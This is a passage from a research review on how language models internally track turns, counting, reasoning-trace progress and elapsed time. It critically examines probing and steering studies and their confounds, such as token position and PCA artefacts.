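A line has at most a few hundred characters, and an error of one or two is often harmless. Counting the items in a long list exactly is much harder. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly computes only the fraction of tokens that are items, which is 0.2 both for 20 items in 100 tokens and for 200 in 1,000. To turn that fraction into a count, the model also needs the total number of tokens, which the 1/t signal gives only roughly in a long text.

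No theory predicts the length at which real models fail, so Dai and Fan (2026) measured it for 205 models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They showed each model a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

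The median counting capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median model stopped counting correctly after 0.045 percent of its context window. Across release years, median capacity grew 1.6-fold while context windows grew about 80-fold. Capacity also depended on the symbols used. One frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 with section signs.

Accuracy typically dropped abruptly, from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range of about a tenth of the capacity. Beyond that capacity, some answers were round numbers that had little to do with the true count, while others were off by exactly 100. In Gemini 3.7 Flash, the last digit stayed correct even when the hundreds were wrong, so the model had retained part of the count.

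Dai and Fan then looked for the count inside six open models. A linear probe could read it at every depth they tested, most accurately in the early layers. Past the model's limit, the early-layer readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer readout fell. If turn counts behave the same way, a last-layer monitor trained on short runs could report fewer and fewer turns as a run gets longer.

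The count is thus partly present but does not reach the answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a related explanation, that the directions encoding counts are almost perpendicular to the directions that make the model output digits (absolute cosine at most 0.032). The angle alone doesn't establish that this causes the failures, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, and later layers could translate between the count and digit directions. Dai and Fan's interventions do support the general idea. Changing the readable count at the last token of the prompt left the answer unchanged, although shifting it at every item, from the middle layers on, moved the answer in three of the six models by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added.

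Transformers may not keep a running count at all. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) compared small networks trained to output as many symbols as they had just seen. The recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next, kept a single number that they raised and lowered, while the transformers recomputed the quantity from the context.

Larger pretrained models seem to do some of both. In three models, Dai and Fan replaced the hidden states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the sequence continue. The model often continued counting from the other sequence's total, giving exactly the expected number in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. The hidden states of the last few items therefore carry a total that includes earlier items, though not reliably.

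Across 77 models that can run with or without written reasoning, the median change in capacity from using it was zero, though the median model used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that notes cannot help much when all items are identical, because nothing ties a written number to a place in the row. Notes do help when the items differ. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count by listing the items they find in a long text. Transferring hidden states from one list to another affected how the model continued the list. These states contained the listed item as well as its number, so the experiment does not isolate the count.

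Counting capacity may be related to how well models handle long tasks. Dai and Fan compared it with a measure of how long a task a model can complete, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The two correlated at 0.74 across 24 models, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability. They found the correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it remained significant after they corrected for the screening. But when they used counting capacity to predict results for models from developers left out of the fit, the improvement in prediction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They do not claim that an agent needs to count well to complete long tasks.

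### Turns and steps

Chat formats put a marker at the start of every message, so a model could count turns by counting markers, even when a turn is hundreds of tokens long. The invented run from the first section has 80 markers by step 40, which is more than the median model can count in a row of identical items.

Counting is harder still in real conversations, because the markers are scattered among other text. When Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with other symbols, the six open models gave the exact number only 10 to 48 percent of the time, at counts they could easily handle in a uniform row. Probes recovered the count to within one item more often than the models gave the exact number. The probe directions for the count and the total length were nearly perpendicular, so the models did not simply use length as a substitute for the count. By analogy, an agent at step 40 may have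 a rough internal estimate of how many turns have passed but is unlikely to have the exact number unless its context states it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a probe to read the turn number. The closest work uses turns for other purposes. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) extracted hidden states at eight points between turns 1 and 15 of conversations, but only to check whether its other measurements stayed stable. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use the turn count only as part of their baseline. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that probes can tell apart the numbered steps in a chain of reasoning, but those steps are short and the model writes the numbers itself.

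A convincing test would have to separate the number of turns from the number of tokens. Turn 20 would come after 2,000 tokens in some conversations and 20,000 in others, and the text would contain no step numbers or timestamps. Researchers would then have to show that changing the model's internal representation of the turn number changes what the agent does, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts.

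Turn number can affect results even when researchers are not studying it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect whether a user had given enough information for a task, so they built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per turn. Each of the 1,661 points at which the model could reply is labeled underspecified until the user has revealed enough, and answerable from then on. Probes trained on the hidden states at these points reached an AUROC of 0.925 to 0.935 in four models.

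The turn number divided by the total number of turns scores 0.934 with no access to the model or the text, so that result is weaker evidence of a signal of missing information than it appears.

A five-turn conversation that becomes answerable at the fourth turn is underspecified at the first three turns and answerable at the last two. Ranking the turns from early to late therefore puts every underspecified one before every answerable one. Kamiński and colleagues had foreseen this problem and included conversations that provide all the needed information early, but these made up only about 21 percent of the total, too few to break the pattern.

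Comparing only points with the same turn number lowered the probes' AUROC to between 0.76 and 0.86. This comparison still doesn't control for relative position. The third turn is the last in a three-turn conversation and the halfway point in a six-turn one, so it is more likely to be answerable in the shorter conversation. Among points with the same turn number, relative position predicted the labels with an AUROC within 0.02 of the probes'.

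The model can't determine its relative position before the conversation ends, but it might estimate the size of the task from what the user has said so far. Kamiński and colleagues consider their results consistent with this but not proof of it. The user's words alone may also be enough to explain the results, since a simple classifier based on which words the user had written scored 0.79 with turn number held fixed, about the same as the probes' average.

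Another result suggests that the probes had learned something specific to these conversations rather than a general signal for missing information. In three of the four models, probes trained to recognise missing information in single questions performed at or below chance on the conversations at the middle and late layers, where such probes normally work best.

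## Progress through a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and special markers show where this trace begins and ends. Once a trace is complete, researchers can label every token with its relative position. This is much harder to do for a whole agent run, so most direct studies of whether models track their own progress use reasoning traces, usually on maths problems. These studies usually label the j-th of N tokens with its trace position, j/N.

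### What the label measures

Token 500 is halfway through a trace of 1,000 tokens but a tenth of the way through one of 5,000. To tell the two cases apart, the model would have to combine the number of tokens so far with an estimate of how many remain.

When reasoning traces have similar lengths, a probe can accurately predict what fraction of a trace is complete from token position alone. For example, a rule could ignore the hidden states and divide each token's position by the average trace length, capping the result at 1. For two traces of 2,800 and 3,200 tokens, its average error is only 0.03. For traces of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, the error is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Low error on traces of similar length is therefore no evidence that a probe reads anything except token position.

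Even when traces differ greatly in length, a probe can still get many of the labels from token position alone. Suppose one trace has 1,000 tokens and another has 5,000. Only the longer trace continues past token 1,000, so a probe trained on both can compute the exact label from token position for 4,000 of the 6,000 tokens. Real datasets contain many lengths, but long traces still supply a large share of the tokens.

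Problem difficulty is another confound. A model that recognises a hard problem can expect a long trace from the start. Dividing the token position by that expected length would give a decent estimate of j/N without any information about how the solution is going.

Trace position also differs from progress, because it rises by the same amount with every token. If a model finds the answer at token 400 of 1,000 and spends the rest checking it, the label is 0.4 when it finds the answer. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words for a set number of rounds, and shows that progress can vary widely at a fixed position. After the third round, a GPT-2 model solved 13.2 percent of the arithmetic word problems on which it had made little progress by the paper's measure, and 73.4 percent of those on which it had made a lot.

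*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) defines progress by how a passage changes the rest of the trace, rather than by j/N. It has the model finish the trace several times from just before the passage and several times from just after it, then compares how often the answers are right and how many more tokens the model needs. If the model needs 2,000 more tokens on average from the start of a 100-token passage and 1,500 from its end, the passage has shortened the expected total by 2,000 − 1,500 − 100 = 400 tokens.

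Hou and colleagues applied this to a small model's trace on a problem about remainders. Three of the first six passages increased the expected total length, by 612, 620 and 941 tokens, while j/N kept rising. These estimates are rough because each average comes from ten samples, so one more correct answer raises the measured accuracy by 0.1. They also take a lot of compute, which helps explain why the larger studies use j/N.

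### Reading trace position from hidden states

Eisenstadt and colleagues trained probes on two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They took 30 problems each from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH-500, and sampled five traces per problem. From the hidden states h of the last layer, they fitted weights θ that minimise the sum over all tokens of

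(θ · h − j/N)²

θ is called the thinking progress vector. The training and test sets contained traces from different problems. A small nonlinear network did no better than the linear probe. A recurrent network, which also uses earlier hidden states, had lower errors and still worked fairly well on GSM8K after training on MATH-500.

Some of their results are hard to explain by token position alone. The probe's error stayed low for both short and long traces, whereas dividing token position by a fixed length would fail on traces much shorter or longer than average. The estimate can also go down, which token position never does. In one trace, the model solves a counting problem, and the estimate drops when it starts again with a different method at token 665. On average, words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" lower the estimate, and words such as "right" and "so" raise it.

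The words in the trace may explain part of this. The last layer's hidden state directly determines the next word, so it contains a lot of information about vocabulary. If "wait" is common in the middle of traces and rare at the end, a probe can learn to lower its estimate whenever the hidden state encodes "wait". This would produce the observed drops even if the model had no estimate of its position. Eisenstadt and colleagues did not compare the probe with a rule based on token position or on the words in the trace.

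Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025, revised 2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, worked with much more data and did include position baselines. They had three small models each write traces for about 25,000 maths questions, divided every trace into ten equal parts, and trained linear probes to identify the part to which a token belongs. They set aside all traces longer than 16,000 tokens to test whether the probes generalise to greater lengths. Probes in the middle layers did best:

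| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Average error (in tenths) | Accuracy, longer traces | Average error (in tenths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 | 21.2% | 2.02 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 | 13.1% | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 | 25.2% | 1.60 |

Random guessing would pick the correct tenth 10 percent of the time, and always answering "the fifth tenth" would be off by 2.5 tenths on average. All three probes clearly beat both baselines on traces of ordinary length, but on long traces the probe for DeepScaleR does worse than the constant answer. A probe that had mostly learned token position would fail in this way. It might learn that token 12,000 usually comes near the end, then predict "near the end" at that token even when it is only halfway through a 24,000-token trace. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that their probes may partly reflect token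 position and expected length.

Other results suggest that the probes also detect something besides position. On traces from three maths benchmarks, the best probe for Qwen3-0.6B was off by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 22.7 to 24.2 for simple rules based on position. For Qwen3-4B on traces above 16,000 tokens, the best probe was off by 13.7 points and the best rule by 36.7. That gap is large, but it comes from only 40 traces and the best of six probes. The rules are also based on a typical length, so they were bound to fail on unusually long traces. A rule that estimated the length separately for each question would be a harder comparison.

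*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* avoids the unknown N by probing for which numbered step comes next, regardless of how many will follow. It uses three variants of Llama 3.1 8B that write "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and takes the hidden state just before each of these labels. A separate probe for each step number predicts whether that step comes next. The probe for Step 1 is more than 99 percent accurate at every layer. For Step 5, accuracy starts between 58 and 77 percent, depending on the model, and passes 90 percent only after layer 6.

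A model could track its current step by copying, since "Step 3:" is already in the text when it is about to write "Step 4:". The study therefore repeated the test with a prompt that did not ask for any format. About a third of the solutions had no step labels and were written as paragraphs, lines, lists or plain sentences. On these solutions, the original probes still reached at least 84 percent accuracy at the best layer for each step.

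This result is weaker than it looks. There are six kinds of boundary (five steps and the final answer), so if all were equally common, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 83 percent of the time. The study compares its probes with others trained on shuffled labels, which reached 59 percent. But training gave extra weight to the rarer class, so those probes were unlikely to always answer "no". Even without the labels, probes could also use token position, because a third paragraph tends to start after more tokens than a second one.

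### Progress reports written by the model

A model can also learn to report its progress. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained their three models on maths traces written by DeepSeek-R1, after inserting a percentage after each passage to show how much of the trace's tokens had been written so far. Because the reports came at fairly regular intervals, a model could learn to add a few points each time without using the content. To discourage this, one version of the training hid earlier reports at random, up to half of them by the end.

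Qwen3-4B with this masking did best. Its reports were off by 0.161 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.238 for dividing the token position by the average length for the same benchmark. Without masking, the model's error was 0.23 to 0.24, no better than that rule. Qwen3-0.6B had an error of 0.28, worse than the roughly 0.25 from reporting 50 percent every time.

Another baseline extrapolates from the model's previous report. If the model reported 20 percent at token 1,000, the implied total is 5,000 tokens, so the baseline predicts 30 percent at token 1,500. For the best model, this baseline was off by 0.168, only slightly more than the model's own reports, so each new report added little to the one before. Its error hardly changed when the researchers deleted all earlier reports from the text, so the model was not simply copying them. Both results would make sense if the model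 estimates the total length early, perhaps from the question, and then mostly tracks its token position.

The reports also transferred to logic and spatial puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Extra Hard. There the best model's error was 0.157, slightly lower than on maths. But dividing by the median length for each type of puzzle gave 0.061, and on the traces of Qwen3-0.6B the same rule reached 0.009 while the model's reports were off by 0.256. An error of 0.009 is possible only if nearly all traces of one type have almost the same length, as they would if most ran into a length limit. This is the situation from the start of this section, in which token position predicts j/N almost perfectly. (The rules use the lengths of completed traces, so they are useful as a check but could not run live.)

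Training lowered the models' accuracy on maths. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 62.7 to 58.1 percent, but training on the same traces without progress reports lowered it to 57.6 percent, so the reports probably did not cause the drop.

Some error in estimating progress is unavoidable because a model that samples its words at random could finish the same partial trace in many ways. A model that has written 1,000 tokens is 56 percent of the way through if it needs 800 more, and 45 percent if it needs 1,200 more. Each figure is about 5 points from their average. To measure this spread, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut 500 traces per model at six places each and had the model continue eight times from every cut. The average deviation was 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.059 for DeepScaleR and 0.027 for Qwen3-4B.

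For Qwen3-4B, the spread in remaining length across continuations is about a sixth of the error in the model's reports. The comparison is approximate because the continuations came from the original models and from only one of the three maths benchmarks. Still, the question and the text so far seem to determine the remaining length much more precisely than the model reports it.

### Making traces shorter or longer

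Eisenstadt and colleagues also steered the models by adding αθ to the hidden state during generation. One problem was to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. The unmodified 32-billion-parameter model kept generating doubts about its approach and had not finished after 2,048 tokens. With α = 100, it gave the correct answer, 720, after 806 tokens.

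They then tested the method on 420 other problems from MATH-500, with a token limit. The table shows how many problems the larger model answered correctly, with the number of wrong answers in brackets. On the remaining problems, the model reached the limit before giving an answer.

| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36 (2) | 154 (2) | 278 (2) |
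| Prompt asking for brevity | 53 (6) | 211 (3) | 316 (5) |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 (6) | 201 (12) | 284 (12) |
| Prompt and steering | 148 (12) | 256 (34) | 300 (37) |

Steering helps most when the limit is tight, because more traces finish in time. With 2,048 tokens, it adds only six correct answers, and the prompt works better alone than with steering. On GSM8K with 1,024 tokens, the model solves 285 of 300 problems with or without steering. At the higher limits, steering produces noticeably more wrong answers, although Eisenstadt and colleagues write that it does not increase the error rate. The smaller model benefits less. With 512 tokens, steering raises its correct answers from 6 to 26, while the prompt raises them to 50. With 2,048 tokens, steering lowers them from 112 to 102.

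Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude from the shorter traces that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation. But they add it after all the attention layers, and this makes another explanation at least as likely. At that point the model only has to score the possible next words, which it does by taking the dot product of the hidden state with an output vector u for each word. After steering, the score is

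u · (h + αθ) = u · h + α(u · θ)

The added term doesn't depend on h, so if we ignore the rescaling step that many models apply before scoring, steering raises or lowers a given word's score by the same amount at every position in the trace. Suppose u · θ is 0.02 for the marker that ends the trace and −0.02 for "wait". With α = 100, the marker's score rises by 2 and the score of "wait" falls by 2, which multiplies the odds of the marker against "wait" by e⁴, or about 55.

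Steering raises the probe's estimate, but no later layer processes the changed hidden state, and later tokens cannot attend to it. Steering can therefore affect the rest of the trace only through the words the model writes. The experiment shows that favouring words typical of late positions makes traces shorter, which would be true whether or not the model tracks its progress.

The steered traces fit this explanation. Asked for the ninth Fibonacci number, the unmodified model opens with "Okay, so I need to find", computes the answer, checks it several times, and stops after 1,872 tokens. The steered model writes a complete, textbook-style solution and stops after 293 tokens. It does not skip ahead, although a model that overestimated its position might. A better test would add the vector in an earlier layer, where the rest of the network could use it, and compare its effect with that of a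 vector built only to make closing words more likely.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* intervenes inside the network, in five middle or five late layers. Its steering vector is the average difference between the hidden state just before the final-answer marker and the hidden states just before the step labels. Adding the vector shortens the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthens the reasoning. Up to a strength of 0.4, accuracy changes by only about one percentage point. Above 0.8, the model gets stuck repeating the same step, so the trace gets longer without any progress.

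This vector has a similar problem. It separates states where the model is about to answer from those where it is about to write another step, so adding it should make the model more likely to answer almost by construction. The result is good evidence that the model has a controllable tendency to stop, but weaker evidence that it has a graded representation of how much of the reasoning is complete.

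Hou and colleagues shortened traces without using position labels. They gave a model the correct answers to 300 maths problems, asked for concise solutions, and recorded the hidden states at the paragraph breaks, which formed a compact region. During normal reasoning, they checked the hidden state at each paragraph break and moved it to the nearest point in the region if it fell outside. Across four models and six benchmarks, this reduced the number of tokens by 12 to 53 percent while maintaining or improving accuracy. A vector can therefore shorten a trace even if it is unrelated to trace position, so shortening alone does not show that a vector encodes progress.

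### The progress helix

In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. They analysed Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models on GSM8K and a controlled arithmetic task, and found that the hidden states follow a curve that completes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning. They found this curve by applying principal component analysis and then splitting the result into waves of different frequencies. The strongest wave completed one cycle per chain (k = 1) and grew from layer to layer.

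PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most of what remains, and so on. Statisticians have known for a long time that it tends to produce waves from data that merely change gradually. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens for a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. If the path has n steps and the space has many more dimensions than that, then at time t the k-th component is proportional to

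cos(πkt/n)

and accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation, which is 61 percent for the first component, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched this formula closely.

The first component makes half a cycle, so it moves from one extreme to the other without turning back. The second makes a full cycle and the third makes one and a half. Their amplitudes are one half and one third of the first component's. When the three are plotted together, the first advances along an axis while the other two go around it about 1.2 times, so a path with no structure looks much like a helix with one turn.

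The frequency analysis has a similar bias. The lowest frequency it can detect is one cycle per chain (k = 1), so it assigns most slow changes to that frequency. Even a quantity that rises in a straight line from start to finish has 61 percent of its variation at k = 1.

Researchers in other fields have described the same artefact. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes it in genetics, where neighbouring populations resemble each other. This similarity is enough to create periodic patterns on maps of the principal components, and researchers can mistake these patterns for traces of migration. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a neuroscience paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which PCA produces from signals that are smooth in time.

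Small differences in timing can have the same effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which all neurons follow the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but each with its own small delay or lead τ. For small shifts,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

so PCA finds a second component that resembles the slope z′(t). The slope is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls, and plotting the two components against each other gives a loop, although there is only one signal. Features of a reasoning trace that peak at slightly different relative positions could produce a loop in the same way.

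The progress helix may still be real. Hidden states are not a random walk, since they jump with every word, and the artefact would be strongest if the analysis averaged or smoothed them over many chains. But it is suspicious that the helix makes exactly one turn per chain. To do so, the signal would have to advance by 1/N of a turn at each token, where N is the number of tokens in the chain, so the model would need a good estimate of N from the beginning. Researchers analysing finished chains already know N, so their analysis can produce a single turn even if the model has no such estimate.

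Running the analysis on only the first half of each chain would help settle this. A real progress signal should then complete half a turn, while the artefact would again complete about one. The same test would help with the character-count curve that T-Tech found in open models, since that curve also makes a single turn over roughly the length of the test lines.

Rufail and colleagues also carried out three interventions:

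- They replaced the natural curve with an artificial helix that turns at constant speed. The model's reasoning collapsed, which they attribute to numerical content stored in the same dimensions.
- They switched off the attention heads that contribute most to the k = 1 wave, and the model wrote longer outputs.
- They moved the hidden states onto a helix that turns faster or slower by a factor γ. This changed the length of the output, and accuracy was highest at γ = 0.85.

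The second and third results suggest that these dimensions influence when the model stops. But the same results would be expected without a helix, because moving a hidden state further along any smooth path from early to late states makes it more like the states near the end, including those in which the model is about to answer. The collapse in the first experiment also shows that the dimensions contain more than progress, so altering them could change the length for other reasons.

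### Longer paths look less direct

The random walk also explains a bias in studies that compare the paths of hidden states on easy and hard problems. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures the directness of a path, which is the straight-line distance between its first and last points divided by the length of the path between them. A straight path scores 1. A random walk of n equal steps ends up about √n steps from its start, so its directness is about √n/n, or 1/√n, which falls as the walk gets longer.

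Gjølbye and colleagues record the hidden state at every tenth token, so a trace of 1,000 tokens has about 100 points and one of 5,000 tokens has about 500. If both were random walks, the shorter trace would have a directness of about 0.10 and the longer one about 0.045. Harder problems usually lead to longer traces, so their paths would look more erratic even if the model reasoned in the same way.

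To correct for this, they fit the average relationship between directness D and trace length N for each model and layer,

D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

and keep only the remainder ε, which is how much more or less direct a path is than others of its length. Suppose an easy problem has a trace of 1,000 tokens with a directness of 0.09, and a hard one has a trace of 5,000 tokens with 0.055. The hard problem's path looks less direct. But if the expected values are 0.10 and 0.045, the easy path is 0.01 below expectation and the hard one 0.01 above it.

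Gjølbye and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all be true). On programming problems, the correction changed the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. The corrected median for the ordinary models was −0.04.

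The two kinds of model differed less in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and hardly at all on the logic puzzles (+0.26 and +0.24). The size of the effect also depends on the formula used for the correction. Because difficulty makes traces longer, correcting for length may also remove part of the real effect of difficulty.

A progress probe needs a similar control. The simplest would compare tokens at the same position in traces of different lengths. Token 500, for example, has a correct progress value of 0.5 in a trace of 1,000 tokens and 0.1 in a trace of 5,000, but a probe that relied only on token position would predict the same value for both. Using several traces of the same problem would also hold difficulty constant. Eisenstadt and colleagues already have suitable data, since they sampled five traces for every problem.

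## Elapsed clock time

Anyone with the finished transcript can work out token position, turn count and trace position from the text, but clock time is not a property of the text, and nothing in a model's computation measures it. Whether a user replies after one second or one week, the same tokens produce the same hidden states, apart from rounding differences.

### From tokens to seconds

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, convert tokens to clock time with the formula

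T_wall = T_tok × V

where T_tok is the number of tokens and V is the time per token. For a model that writes 50 tokens a second, V is 0.02 seconds, so 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds. V stays fairly constant during generation, and a model that knew its own speed could estimate the time by counting. But the speed depends on hardware that the model has no information about. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a remote service and 20 seconds on a home computer.

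The conversion doesn't work for text that comes from elsewhere. A user can spend five minutes typing ten words, or paste ten pages in a second. Tools cause the same problem in an agent's run. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, therefore split the total time of a run into generation time and tool time, summed over its steps:

t_all = Σ t_gen + Σ t_tool

Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens and then calls a tool that runs for 20 minutes and returns a single line. The total elapsed time is 1,240 seconds, but an estimate based on the token count would be only about 40 seconds.

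An agent may therefore face three different questions about time:

- How long has it been generating? The answer requires a token count and a speed.
- How long did it wait for a user or a tool? The answer requires a clock reading, or knowledge of how long such waits usually last.
- How long will a piece of work take? The answer requires a forecast of both the generation and the waiting.

### Judging duration by length

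Wang and colleagues propose that models treat tokens as units of time and infer duration from the length of a text. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies, with one reply much longer than the other, and asked which had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed. Some prompts also included token counts, or timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

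| Model | Text only | With token counts | Timestamps contradict length | Same, with token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

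The two reasoning models, in the last two rows, relied on the timestamps. The two smallest models mostly chose the longer reply even when the timestamps showed that it had taken less time, and token counts made this worse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can perceive the passage of time, but their results support only the weaker claim that models associate longer texts with longer writing times. A rule that always picks the longer reply would get every text-only item right. The models also compared two finished texts written by someone else, so they didn't need to track how long their own work took. The researchers measured only the models' answers, not their hidden states.

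In another experiment, users added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". The models' answers became about 11 percent shorter on common-sense questions, 8 percent shorter on school maths and 6 percent shorter on hard science questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a model could do this by associating hurry with short answers, without estimating any duration.

The third experiment was a game in which the model searches an 8 × 8 grid for a bomb before it explodes. Every 500 tokens of reasoning used up a set amount of game time, such as 5 seconds. QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote less per step as time ran out, but their token use stayed stable in a version without a time limit. The models thus responded to the time left, but they did not have to track it because the game displayed the remaining seconds at every step.

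### Waiting between messages

After an hour, an agent should look up a share price again but need not recheck the radius of the Earth. Cheng and colleagues built their dataset, TicToc, from 1,864 conversations involving such choices in 76 scenarios. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept 3,016 versions with clear judgments, 1,112 for a new tool call and 1,904 for a direct answer.

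A model's score is the average of its accuracy on these two groups. Timestamps should lead it to call tools more often when the information is stale and less often when it is still good, but most of the 18 models called tools more often in both groups. If a model raises its call rate from 30 to 60 percent in each group, its score stays at 0.5, because (0.3 + 0.7)/2 equals (0.6 + 0.4)/2. This helps explain why no model scored above 65 percent with timestamps. In a simpler version, Cheng and colleagues told the models the length of the gap directly, and the scores hardly improved.

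The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information is. This mistake is similar to that of a progress probe that has learned token position, but it affects what the agent does.

The reasoning traces suggest the models rarely considered the time. Fewer than 4 percent of the traces from the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but helped most other models only slightly.

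Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. All of them agreed with people far more often afterwards, even in scenarios not included in the training. The untrained models had also been given the timestamps but did not use them well. But part of the gain may be specific to the dataset, because the time gaps in the training and test conversations came from the same distributions.

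Without timestamps, the TicToc conversations contain almost no evidence of how long the final gap lasted. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, studied a case where the model can work out the elapsed time from the text. Two copies of a model negotiate a job offer and have to agree within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. A simulated clock advances as if each message were spoken at 150 words a minute, and the prompt explains this rule. A 75-word message takes 30 seconds, so an agent could track the time by estimating the number of words so far.

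OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in only 12 of 300 negotiations when it was told the time limit once at the start, compared with 97 of 300 when every message showed the seconds left. When the limit was a number of turns instead, at least 98 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, so the model can negotiate under a limit. But poor time-tracking is not the only possible explanation for its failures, because a repeated instruction to act with urgency that didn't mention time produced even more deals than the countdown.

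In a later batch, Sehgal and colleagues told the models to calculate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7 to 35.7 percent, above the 23.7 percent it reached with a countdown. Repeating the original time limit at every turn raised the rate only from 2.3 to 6.7 percent. This model, at least, seems able to estimate the time well enough to act on it, but doesn't do so unless told. GPT-4.1 gained less from the instruction (43.3 to 55.7 percent), and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with it. Sehgal and colleagues say their behavioural study cannot explain these differences, and they call for probing studies.

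### Estimating how long a task takes

Garikaparthi asked models to estimate how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them doing the tasks, which took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times too long. Both models' estimates correlated with the true durations (0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o), but those of two small open models did not.

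The larger models seem to have judged duration by difficulty. In 11 pairs of tasks, the task rated harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of those pairs. The sample is small, and so are some of the time differences. In Garikaparthi's example, the two tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

Estimates made after a task were not consistently more accurate than those made before it. GPT-5's estimates improved, to 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19 seconds. But GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and "30 seconds" for agentic tasks that had taken 10 minutes.

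More recent agents forecast their run times better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, while the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. However, they rose roughly in proportion to the true duration, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones.

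A model's time forecasts can be accurate on average without reflecting how long each task takes. In a preliminary study on programming tasks, the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted around an hour and a half for most tasks, and neither model's forecasts varied much with the length of the task. Opus 4.8's forecasts were only 1.16 times too long on average, because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long.

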